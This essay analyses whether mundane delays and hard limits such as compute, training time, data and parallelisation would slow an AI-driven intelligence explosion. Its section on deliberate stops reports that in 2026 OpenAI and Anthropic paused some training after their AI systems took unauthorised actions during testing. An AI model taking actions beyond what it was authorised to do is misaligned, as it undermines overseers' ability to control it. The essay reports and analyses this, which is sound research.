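A commenter replied that the systems in the forecast would also work thirty times faster than people. Even if they were only as good as people at the ten awkward activities, they would finish them in a thirtieth of the time, which would raise the limit from 100 to 3,000. Another part of the discussion compares AI research with pure mathematics. If a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians ran at a thousand times human speed, a commenter would expect mathematics to advance more than a thousand times faster,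 however varied a mathematician's tasks are.

These are good replies to Newman, but they don't address the objection about mundane obstacles. The limit rises to 3,000 only if the AI systems do the ten activities themselves. If the last 1% is time spent waiting for a person to sign something, faster thinking doesn't shorten it, and the limit is 100 again. Pure mathematics is also an unusually favourable case, because a mathematician with a new idea doesn't need a cluster slot, a data licence or a security review to work on it.

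Newman was persuaded by Greenblatt's proposal to read each milestone as a statement about the weakest capability involved. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the forecast, wrote that the milestones should cover everything researchers and engineers at AI companies now do to make the systems better at AI research. In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI systems had reached each milestone. He added that milestones defined so broadly might take longer to reach.

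Lifland's definition, however, leaves out people outside the research staff whose approval a project may need. When asked about activities that researchers and engineers don't do, he was inclined to exclude most of them, and the main one he could think of was data collection. An AI system could therefore meet the definition of a superhuman AI researcher while the company still waited two weeks for each contract. In that case, the forecast's 25-fold speed-up would be too high unless it came from somewhere else.

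Newman still had some doubts of this kind. He wrote that a 2,000-fold speed-up leaves no room for even very minor problems, unless the AI systems can fix them or work around them. One example was the delay between the first models that are superhuman at all the relevant activities and their full adoption across the organisation. He conceded that this delay might not matter inside a leading AI company, and meant it only to show that a forecast could miss something. Greenblatt and others in the discussion thought a shortage of computing power was the more serious limit, which raises the separate question of to what extent better research can make up for fewer chips.

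The discussion also covered Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take the law into account. One of the forecast's authors agreed that this was a fair criticism, since forecasting AI progress resembles planning and may suffer from the planning fallacy. A commenter answered that human researchers would have met the same surprises, so the surprises lengthen the human-only estimate without changing the speed-up. That is true of surprises in the research, which AI systems would also deal with faster, but not of a wait that takes the same number of days for humans and AI systems.

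Another author reported making the opposite mistake. Three years earlier they had expected human-level AI around 2060, but by 2025 their estimate had moved to about 2031, partly because AI had done better on tests than expected. Newman accepted this as a reason not to add extra time automatically.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the team's earlier model did. Much of the change comes from lower estimates of how far AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. People still do part of the work in that period, so Amdahl's law limits the speedup most then. After full automation, AI systems would have taken over this work, so the change doesn't show that mundane obstacles would slow a company at that stage.

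### Thorstad's bottleneck argument

Thorstad uses the same arithmetic in a broader case for doubting the singularity hypothesis, which he defines as the claim that self-improving AI systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Bottlenecks are one of his five reasons for doubting it. Drawing on work by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, he argues that if nine-tenths of an algorithm's component processes get faster and the rest can't, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster. He expects self-improvement to run into the same problem, because speeding up the whole means speeding up every part.

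The tenfold limit holds only if the slow tenth of the components also takes a tenth of the time. If those components take 1% of the time, the limit is a hundredfold. Counting obstacles is therefore a poor way to judge their effect. At an AI company, ten approvals that each take an hour cause less delay than one that takes a month.

In discussing bottlenecks, Thorstad writes that a single one is enough to slow growth. Thorstad makes a stronger claim in the summary a few pages later, that a single one would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion. The worked example supports only the first claim. A fixed delay of one month caps the pace of new generations but still leaves room for twelve doublings a year. To halt growth, a bottleneck would have to stop new generations altogether or make each improvement much smaller than the last.

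Most of the bottlenecks Thorstad discusses are not mundane. His examples include algorithms that may already be close to the best possible, and the time it takes to mine materials, build factories and generate power. His argument therefore helps explain how a small leftover could set the pace of the whole, but gives little evidence that mundane obstacles in particular would be slow to clear.

The objection is stronger when combined with another of Thorstad's reasons, that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Suppose the first generation improves the systems by 100%, the second by 50%, the third by a third, and so on. After n generations, the systems are n + 1 times as good as at the start. If generations keep getting shorter without limit, this still leads to a blow-up, because the company completes them faster and faster. With a fixed delay of a month per generation,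 the systems are at most 13 times as good after a year and 121 times as good after ten. The same delay left room for a 4,096-fold increase in the earlier example, but here it allows only linear growth, so its effect depends heavily on how much each generation adds.

Thorstad argues that these obstacles put the burden of proof on people who predict a singularity, not that they make one impossible. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a 2025 paper by Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, responds to this challenge. According to their announcement, the paper separates a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. For the strong version, they offer evidence on progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when strong growth would occur.

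In the discussion below the announcement, one of the paper's authors considers how much research a company gains by copying an AI researcher, and imagines duplicating a talented engineer called Ava. The copies would start with the same ideas but could retrain and develop new ones, while a company that kept hiring people would have to hire weaker and weaker candidates. The author concludes that research effort should grow roughly in proportion to the number of copies. A critic answers that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all of Ava's blind spots. Neither position bears directly on waiting time, because more copies of Ava would make the research faster (a larger s in Amdahl's formula) but would not shorten a regulator's fixed thirty-day review.

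*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, another reply to the philosophical critics, concedes more to them. It treats the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable but holds that self-improvement could still change AI systems' capabilities quickly, in ways that matter for safety. A fixed recurring delay is compatible with that view if the delay is short and each generation still brings a large improvement.

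## Which mundane obstacles would remain inside an AI company?

How much a leftover delay matters depends on which step of a research generation it holds up and whether it recurs in the next generation. The steps are much the same at any company that trains large models.

Someone has an idea for a better training method and tries it on a small scale. Bugs in the code may delay the test, or other people may be using the machines. If the small experiments go well, a research lead has to choose between this idea and other teams' ideas for the next large training run. The company also needs data and training environments, which are simulated tasks for a model to practise on. Some of these require a licence or a safety review. During the large run, which can last months, chips and cables fail. Staff then have to test the finished model, and someone has to approve its use, before it can start work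 on its own successor.

This route has four kinds of obstacles. Faults are broken software and failed machines. Coordination obstacles arise when teams have to share a cluster or agree on priorities. Permission obstacles are reviews and decisions by security staff, lawyers and executives. Physical handling means replacing parts and installing equipment.

Toner and colleagues found that leading companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them. A late public launch therefore costs a company revenue but need not delay the next generation of models.

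### Faults

In an online discussion, a machine-learning researcher describes spending most of the working day on silly technical problems. The researcher had expected these to go away with experience, but they only changed. Beginners struggle to install software, while experienced researchers look for deadlocks in code that runs across many machines. Another participant adds that the more novel an idea is, the less the existing tools fit it. If so, faults will keep appearing as long as researchers keep trying new things.

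In March 2024, Forethought interviewed five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to find out how much time such problems waste. It asked them to imagine that thirty copies of every employee worked at the company, each thinking thirty times as fast as a human. It also asked how much faster work would go if no experiment ever had a bug, and how much faster if the company divided its staff and machines better between projects. The answers about bugs apply only to the experimental part of a project, while those about allocation apply to the whole project.

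| Researcher | No bugs | Better allocation of staff and machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% faster | 20% faster |
| 2 | 1.5 to 2 times as fast | About as large a gain as from having no bugs |
| 3 | 2 to 5 times as fast | 10 to 100 times as fast |
| 4 | 2 to 5 times as fast | Not much difference |
| 5 | 5% faster | 5% faster |

Interviews with five people from Forethought's own contacts can't settle how much time is lost to bugs. Their estimates of the gain from eliminating bugs range from almost nothing to fivefold, and they may not have meant the same thing by a bug. A broad definition that came up in the interviews includes running a flawless experiment and then realising that the question was misguided. Avoiding that takes insight, so it isn't a mundane obstacle. The interviewees also pointed out that large runs lose little time to bugs, because staff usually try the code at a small scale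 first.

Fully automated research would include fixing bugs, so high estimates of the time lost to bugs don't support the objection. A company that loses half its time to bugs today would gain more from full automation than one that loses 5%.

Companies have published counts of how often large training runs are interrupted. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports that developers still usually restarted interrupted jobs by hand because the standard software couldn't recover by itself. Meta had already automated most of this work when it trained Llama 3, a language model with 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of that run, which used about 16,000 GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation. Meta had planned 47 of them, for example to update firmware or change the dataset. The other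 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours.

Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Faulty GPUs caused 148 stops and failures in the GPUs' memory another 72. Software bugs caused 54, and network switches and cables 35. One failed GPU could force the whole job to restart, since all the GPUs had to work in step. Even so, useful training took up more than 90% of the time, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times.

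Later runs did better. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Chinese company behind TikTok reached up to 97% useful time in a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs. When ByteDance's software can't tell which machine is at fault, it removes a whole group of suspects so that training can continue. It also holds some code changes until the next failure stops the job anyway. Faults with a clear error message take two to fifteen minutes to locate, but others need people for much longer. Engineers spent more than an hour and a half diagnosing one job that had frozen without an error message, and finding some GPUs that made occasional arithmetic errors took over eight hours of testing.

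Over three months, staff at ByteDance interrupted training jobs 9,582 times, mainly to improve the code or test a new configuration. These deliberate interruptions, rather than failures, made up about 17% of the incidents that Wan and colleagues counted across the company's training jobs. Faster research could make such restarts more frequent, because there would be more improvements to add.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives Meta's figures for 2026. A recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training, and software again handled most failures. The main exception was numerical errors, which caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced these to seven machines in investigations that took several hours to several days.

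At 100,000 GPUs, however, Meta expected a failure every 18 minutes, and a full restart took up to ten minutes. That would leave 44% of the time for training. Salpekar and colleagues designed a method that restarts only the group of GPUs with the fault while the others carry on. It cut the interruption to about three minutes and raised useful time to 80%. A run that needs 100 days of useful training would take about 227 days at 44% and 125 days at 80%. Because Meta needed a new design to achieve this, failures at that scale were an engineering research problem rather than a mundane obstacle.

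New hardware can have a similar effect. *SIGMA* (2025), a paper on training with newly introduced AI chips, describes frequent disruptions that keep part of the cluster out of use and waste thousands of chip-hours a week. Engineers had no standard categories for the new failures, which delayed automatic detection and recovery. A company that changes its chips or greatly enlarges its cluster may have to re-solve problems that its automation used to handle.

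### Coordination

The simplest coordination obstacle is a queue for machines. The Salamandra language models began training on a new cluster. According to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), once the cluster opened to other users, every new job had to wait until enough machines were free, and someone had to resubmit the job by hand after each failure. The report notes that scheduling software can remove some of this work by lining up the next job in advance.

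A large AI company has its own clusters but must divide them between teams. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) attributes low GPU use to fixed allocations and cautious operating habits, and cites an analysis of Microsoft's clusters that found median utilisation of about 52%. That figure probably overstates the waste from poor coordination, because a GPU can also be underused when the program running on it is inefficient. One of Forethought's interviewees thought there was little left to gain, at least in large experiments, because companies already work hard to use their GPUs efficiently.

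Deciding which projects get the machines is harder to automate than queueing. Nathan Lambert argues in *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 Interconnects essay, that AI companies will always have political disputes over resources because human research leaders rank above both the researchers and the AI systems. But he says this "isn't a substantial friction" and expects it to have only a very minor effect on the rate of improvement. Current AI systems mostly make local improvements that cost less than a million dollars a day. Lambert doubts that a company would set aside billions of dollars' worth of computing power for AI systems to experiment with from start to finish.

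He had made a similar point on Interconnects in reply to *AI 2027*, arguing that laboratories were unlikely to give AI researchers free rein while computing power was so scarce. A reader answered that if the AI systems were making very fast progress, their efficiency gains would soon save more computing power than the systems used. That is a good reason for a company to give them the computing power, but its leaders would still need evidence that the progress was real, and they might reasonably want to see results from a smaller share first.

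Ross Taylor, who worked on language models at Meta, thinks internal politics does much more damage. In Interconnects' *Interviewing Ross Taylor on the state of AI*, he calls most major language-model projects "politics-bound" and says that most laboratories change direction every week. He thinks laboratories differ little in talent and usually produce bad models because they failed to get resources to good people. Taylor admits that he is generalising from his own experience. He and Lambert may both be right, since resource allocation could delay a well-run company by a few days and a badly run one by most of a research generation.

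The people who settle these disputes today are mostly research leads and executives, and automation could make their job easier or harder. One of Forethought's interviewees thought that a company staffed mostly by AI systems might avoid wasteful projects and slow communication, perhaps because many of the workers would be copies of one model. But the same researcher suspected that most progress comes from a few exceptional experiments that companies run anyway. Another interviewee worried that thousands of AI workers would mainly create more code for each other to review.

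Full automation would cover the research leads' work but not necessarily the executives'. If AI systems allocate machines within a fixed budget, humans no longer need to settle the disputes between teams, but they still have to decide whether to grant requests to exceed the budget.

### Permission

Permission obstacles are the hardest to measure. Companies publish far more about chip failures than about legal delays, so contracts and security reviews have no equivalent of the Llama 3 figures. The person who clears these obstacles is the reviewer, lawyer or executive responsible for approval, or someone outside the company, such as a data owner or an independent tester.

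Automation can also add to the review queue. Toner and colleagues mention an employee at a leading AI company who used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new training environments, far more than he could have made alone. If a reviewer needed half an hour for each, the thousand would take 500 hours, or more than twelve working weeks for one person. Ten reviewers could finish in a little over a week, so more labour can remove this obstacle. But if AI systems produced a thousand environments every day, the company would need more than sixty full-time reviewers to keep up.

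Toner and colleagues describe a possible "expanding pie" future, in which people keep discovering that further progress in research needs some new contribution that AI systems can't yet make. Review could follow the same pattern even after research itself no longer needs people, because every increase in output gives reviewers more to approve.

A company can shorten the queue by checking only a sample, by approving a whole class of changes in advance, or by letting AI systems do the checking. All of these reduce human oversight, and the company has to decide whether to accept that. If it requires a person to check everything, the delay comes from that policy and will last until the policy changes.

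### Physical handling

People still have to replace failed parts and install new machines. Forethought lists maintaining and expanding physical infrastructure, and meeting stakeholders in person, as work that might not be automated immediately. Toner and colleagues also list non-research work that research depends on, including buying or renting hardware, managing it and raising the money to pay for it.

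Repairs rarely delay a training run for long, because companies keep spare machines ready. When Meta's software requests a replacement GPU during a restart, getting one can take up to five minutes, but it takes much less with a few GPUs on standby. A technician can repair the failed machine later, while the run continues. The speed of the repair matters only when the spares run out or the software can't identify the faulty machine. Wan and colleagues note that no company has enough spares to replace an entire cluster of tens of thousands of GPUs, so finding the faulty machine is essential.

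Installing equipment takes far longer, but a "software" intelligence explosion would need only repairs and spare parts. If the next generation does need a bigger cluster, the obstacles would be more than mundane, because making the chips and supplying the power take time however well the company manages the project.

### Deliberate stops

Some delays occur because a company has decided to stop. A person with authority could end such a stop at once, so it technically passes the test for a mundane obstacle. But the company chose this delay for a reason, unlike the delay from an unsigned contract that everyone wants signed. Calling it a dumb impediment would assume that the reason is a bad one.

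OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in the summer of 2026, after their AI systems had taken unauthorised actions during testing. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run remained on hold, though smaller training runs and evaluations continued. In September, OpenAI said it had restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental ones.

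On 31 August, Anthropic said it had paused reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments for several weeks on models it hadn't yet released, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports. It had also paused outside organisations' cybersecurity evaluations of such models, and briefly its own. Most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by the time of the post, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, but some high-risk environments still needed manual review, and others needed an updated version of the software that monitors the model's behaviour.

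News reports differ on whether the outside evaluations had restarted. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company lifted the pause, while Gizmodo reported that the post gave no date for lifting it.

The pauses also took staff away from other work. Anthropic had been moving people to security since early April, including about 150 product engineers, and Gizmodo quotes the company as saying that this took priority over research where necessary. While engineers work on security, they can't remove obstacles in other projects.

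After the companies decided to stop, only some of the things they were waiting for were mundane. Anthropic could clear the environments that needed manual review by assigning more reviewers. But in a later assessment of the incidents, it wrote that the most worrying behaviour remains difficult to identify before release, and that monitoring gets harder as models advance. It called this problem "unsettled science". More staff may help, but a company can't schedule the discovery of a reliable test.

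A two-week pause is short for most projects. But at the 25-fold speed-up that the *AI 2027* forecast gives for a superhuman AI researcher, a complete two-week stop would lose as much research as humans would do in 350 days. The pauses in 2026 were partial, because both companies continued other work. Neither has said how much its pause will delay its next model.

It is hard to predict how often companies will stop. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first leading laboratory to commit to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. According to the same report, Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but weakened that promise in February 2026. A few months later it paused some training anyway, so its written commitments were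 a poor guide to what it did that summer.

### Which obstacles come back?

All four kinds can recur, but some individual obstacles need clearing only once. A company writes its recovery software once and then adapts it. Moving work into a more secure environment may also be a one-time task, if the next model can use that environment too.

Faults recur in every generation, but the time lost to them depends on how much computing that generation needs. If failures take up 5% of a training run, a run of 100 days loses five days and a run of ten days loses half a day. This slows every generation by the same proportion and doesn't set a minimum length for any of them. New chips and larger clusters can raise the percentage for a while, as they did at Meta. Repair time also scales roughly with the amount of computing, as long as the spares last.

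Coordination takes a minimum amount of time if people make the decisions on a human schedule. Suppose executives meet once a week to decide which projects get the largest share of the cluster, and every new generation of AI systems needs their approval. The company can't complete more than one generation a week, even if AI prepares the proposals in seconds. If executives saw research speeding up, they would probably meet more often, or set a budget and let the AI systems work within it.

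Approving each new model is the most likely source of a fixed, recurring delay. A company can't reuse its approval of the previous model because the new one may behave differently. Companies could shorten reviews as they gain experience, but in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic added new checks and monitoring to their training. Anthropic expects the monitoring to get harder with each advance in its models.

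## Which remaining limits are not mundane?

Even if an AI company signed every contract on the day it arrived and approved every new model within the hour, its automated researchers would still need chips to test their ideas on, data to train with, and time for each model to finish training. If there were enough of them, they would also start to repeat one another's work. These are hard limits, so an argument based on one of them doesn't support the "dumb impediments" objection.

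The newest overview of these limits is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include some at OpenAI and Anthropic. They think a software-driven explosion could overcome these limits, but they describe the evidence as mixed and in some cases indirect.

### Computing power for experiments

Researchers usually can't tell whether a new training method works without training models with it, which takes chips. A company that gained a million automated researchers but no new chips would have far more ideas than it could test. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes this shortage of chips for experiments from shortages of chips for running the AI researchers and for training the next model.

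Economists use a production function to describe how two inputs combine. The usual one in this debate is:

Y = (aL^ρ + (1 − a)K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, L is the amount of research labour, human or AI, and K is the computing power for experiments. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour counts relative to compute. The exponent ρ, which can't exceed 1, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Measured relative to today, Y, L and K all start at 1.

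When ρ is below 0, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. With unlimited labour, only the compute term is left, and Y approaches (1 − a)^(1/ρ) × K. For a = 0.5, ρ = −0.4 and K = 1, this limit is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7. Progress therefore never exceeds 5.7 times today's speed, however many researchers the company adds and however good they are. Doubling the compute would double this ceiling.

The table shows how many times faster than today progress would be with a = 0.5 and no additional compute.

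| Research labour | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 million times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No ceiling |

Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, took the figure of −0.4 from an estimate for US manufacturing and argued that an explosion driven by software alone would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson uses this formula to reconstruct their argument, which he then disputes.

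Davidson doubts that estimates from the wider economy apply to AI research. They come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times.

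A company might also learn to work with fewer chips per researcher. Estimates of ρ tend to be higher over longer periods, and the economist Chad Jones has suggested that firms need time to invent methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks fast AI systems might invent these methods in days or weeks. The systems could also pursue improvements that need few large experiments, such as better software around an existing model. Only one of these approaches has to work.

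Davidson bases his estimate of ρ mostly on the ceiling. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, such as optimising every part of the system and stopping unpromising experiments early, he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and doubts one below 30. That puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. Davidson admits that a sceptic can accept a low ceiling instead, since nobody has observed research with unlimited labour.

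He concludes that compute probably wouldn't block the early stages of an explosion but could well do so later. By the time labour has grown a thousandfold, though, his estimates of the speed-up already range from tenfold to 32-fold. Allowing for this limit, he tentatively gives a 10–40% chance of a very large explosion, meaning a gain equivalent to 100,000 times as much training compute in less than a year, without more hardware.

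### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to replace the factory figures with 2014–2024 data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is below 1, ρ is negative and there is a ceiling.

Their method relies on companies choosing the cheapest mix of staff and compute. If H is the number of staff, w the cost of employing one and r the price of compute, the production function implies:

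ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + a constant

σ measures how strongly a company shifts from staff to compute when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. In the baseline version, Whitfill and Wu found σ = 2.58, so labour can readily replace compute and compute sets no ceiling.

The other version replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, meaning experiments close in size to its largest training runs. The resulting estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

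The two versions lead to different conclusions about the same spending. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it, as we would expect if they could substitute compute for labor. But the largest models grew so quickly that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. On that measure, companies spent a growing share on the input that was becoming more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

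Neither estimate is solid, partly because there are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. For lack of better data, Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The baseline has better data, but adding the size of training runs to its equation changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if the baseline described research correctly.

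A later estimate, from a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, adjusts the price of compute used in the baseline. Better algorithms let a company do more with the same chips, so rental prices understate how quickly compute has become cheaper. If algorithmic efficiency is assumed to double every eight months, the baseline σ falls to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu report this result as a robustness check and call it qualitatively similar to the original, although it moves σ from above 1 to below 1. With a = 0.5 and fixed compute, a σ of 0.89 implies a ceiling of roughly 300.

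The assumption behind the correction also weakens the ceiling, however. Whitfill and Wu describe progress in algorithms as:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

In this equation, A is the quality of the algorithms and F is the research effort that labour and compute produce together. The exponent φ reflects whether improvements get easier or harder to find, λ accounts for duplicated work, and θ is a constant. If compute is fixed and σ is below 1, F has a ceiling, so explosive growth requires φ to be above 1. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, since it would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could also produce an explosion. But suppose better algorithms increase the effective compute available for experiments as well as for running the AI researchers. Doubling A then doubles both inputs, so F doubles too, whatever σ is. Explosive growth then requires only that φ + λ exceed 1.

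The dispute depends largely on whether small experiments show what will work in large models. If they do, more efficient algorithms let a company run more useful experiments on the same chips. If only near-frontier experiments are useful, the number it can run stays fixed, because more efficient training also makes its frontier models more capable, and experiments near that new frontier take as much compute as before.

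Davidson argues from recent history that small experiments are often enough. Over the past ten years, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so fewer near-frontier experiments have been possible, and he sees no sign that this slowed algorithmic progress. But total compute grew throughout that decade, and some of the progress may have depended on it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency might come from a few innovations that help more at larger scales. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs and relatively small ones in little runs. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers might find far fewer improvements of this kind. In a later post, Davidson concedes that this could "very plausibly block" a software explosion.

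Limited compute can prevent an explosion even if progress has no ceiling. Much of the debate concerns a quantity called r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles once. If r stays above 1 after full automation, progress accelerates. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI. Chan and colleagues calculate that, if r stayed at those levels and nothing else got in the way, progress would speed up tenfold within about a year and a half.

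However, that calculation leaves out the cost of experiments. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. Even at ρ = 0, where there is no ceiling, they would cut r by a factor of three, because only the labour third grows by itself. That puts r between about 0.4 and 0.6, too low to sustain the feedback loop. Davidson, in the Forethought note, thinks r is comfortably high enough to sustain it at ρ = 0. So they disagree about more than the shape of the production function.

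### Training time

An AI system can't help design its successor until it has been trained enough to be useful. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can currently take three months or more. If every generation needs a new three-month run, and each run needs the previous generation's finished work, the company completes at most four generations a year. If each generation doubles some measure of ability, a thousandfold increase takes two and a half years, compared with ten months when the only delay was a month-long review of each generation.

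Buying more chips helps only up to a point. As Trammell explains, some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones to finish. A company with more chips can run more experiments at the same time, but it needs better technology, such as faster chips, to shorten each sequence of calculations.

One way around the problem is to train more efficiently. Suppose each generation discovers methods that make training four times as efficient. The company could keep its runs at three months and put the whole gain into a more capable model. Or it could halve the length of the run and still train with the equivalent of twice as much compute as before. If it halved the length every time, the runs would take three months, six weeks, three weeks and so on, and would total less than six months. Each generation would improve less than it would with three-month runs.

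The other workaround is to keep improving an existing model. After the main training run, developers can train it further on particular skills, give it better tools or let it think for longer about each problem. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* counts these gains as software progress in its simulation, along with better algorithms and data. A company could make many such improvements during the next long training run and use the improved model in its research straight away.

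Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, propose both workarounds but say it is unclear how far either can go. They know of no direct evidence on how much the wait for training would slow an explosion. If the biggest advances need a new model trained from scratch, the improvements in between will make up for only part of the wait.

### Data

Today's models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and from examples that experts produce. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026), Davidson accepts that a shortage of good data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. But he expects that once that research is automated, data shortages would slow an explosion without stopping it from accelerating.

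He isn't much concerned about the quantity of data, because software progress means getting the same ability from less compute and less data, and researchers can reuse data across experiments. He expects more trouble from what the data covers. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it. If AI systems invent a replacement, nobody will have written about it. They could add their own description to the next model's training data, but current models need far more examples than people do, so they wouldn't learn much from a handful of papers.

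Data quality is the other difficulty. Companies can now improve their data by filtering out poor material or paying specialists for demonstrations. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models for its systems to learn from. Once AI systems surpass the specialists, they will have to create examples better than any that exist. Davidson thinks they can, partly because it is often easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it. But creating these examples will use a lot of computing power, so a shortage of data can lead to a shortage of compute.

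Davidson argues that progress would still accelerate because these handicaps affect every stage about equally. If poor data made every generation in the earlier 24-month example take 50% longer, the whole series would take 36 months, but each generation would still take half as long as the one before. He would be surprised if data problems made an explosion take more than twice as long.

That conclusion depends on the delay shrinking as research speeds up. If every new technique required a month of observation in the outside world, that fixed delay would cap the pace of progress. Davidson gives reasons to think most of the data for AI research can come from computers, but he has no measurements of how the delay would change.

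Some people Transformer interviewed expect data to matter much more. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training environments for AI companies. One of its projects needs experts at attacking AI systems, and he says there are only so many top ones to hire. He warns that if a company tries to build environments too quickly, "you'll just produce slop". Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that many research skills take practice that no existing data can replace.

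McIntyre's evidence is first-hand, but it describes a period when human experts still build the environments, so it is mainly relevant to when full automation will arrive.

Transformer also reports that models need realistic data to learn how messy real-world settings work, but can't generate that data until they have learned more about those settings. Sceptics point to self-driving cars, which have taken decades to develop because safety limits how quickly they can learn on real roads. Dwarkesh expects models to need huge numbers of expert demonstrations in every field.

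These objections are stronger for the wider economy than for AI research. An AI system can often change a training method, get a result quickly and try again, whereas Chan and colleagues note that progress in fields such as biology may depend on slower and more expensive feedback. Still, Davidson expects a learning method developed on computer tasks to transfer to other work. He calculates that a thousand people in a given job could record 300 years of work experience within four months, though he lists several reasons why their employers might refuse to allow it.

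### How many researchers can work at once

Most models of an intelligence explosion already allow for duplicated work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, raises research effort to the power λ, and when λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the pace of progress. With λ = 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast, and a million times as many make it a thousand times as fast. The pace has no upper limit in this model, so a large enough staff could make any amount of progress in an afternoon.

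Trammell finds this implausible and gives the example of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could double it in ten minutes. They have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times, and each round depends on the last.

In his model, a company's useful research effort is either the total effort available or the amount its "parallelization technology" can absorb, whichever is smaller. Parallelization technology means the tools and methods for dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results. One of his examples is Anthropic's software for managing teams of AI agents. If a company's methods can keep only ten thousand researchers usefully busy, another ten thousand add nothing until the methods improve.

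What happens after full automation depends on how quickly that technology improves:

- If it keeps pace with the growth in research effort, it never holds anyone up, and the usual models are right.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology that the researchers are working on, an explosion still happens, but more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth won't keep accelerating.

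This makes the usual evidence for an explosion incomplete. Forecasters often argue that AI algorithms have improved faster than research effort has grown, so progress should accelerate if the research workforce grows with the algorithms. Trammell agrees that there would be no explosion if algorithms had improved more slowly than research effort grew. If they have improved faster, we also need to know how quickly companies can learn to use more researchers at once.

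Automated researchers have some advantages here. A new copy can start with everything its colleagues know and can read their code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell therefore expects a large one-off increase in how many researchers can work together when AI systems replace people. Copies of one model tend to have the same biases, but he thinks developers could eventually make a team of AI systems more varied than a human one. AI systems can also speed up research by becoming more intelligent rather than more numerous.

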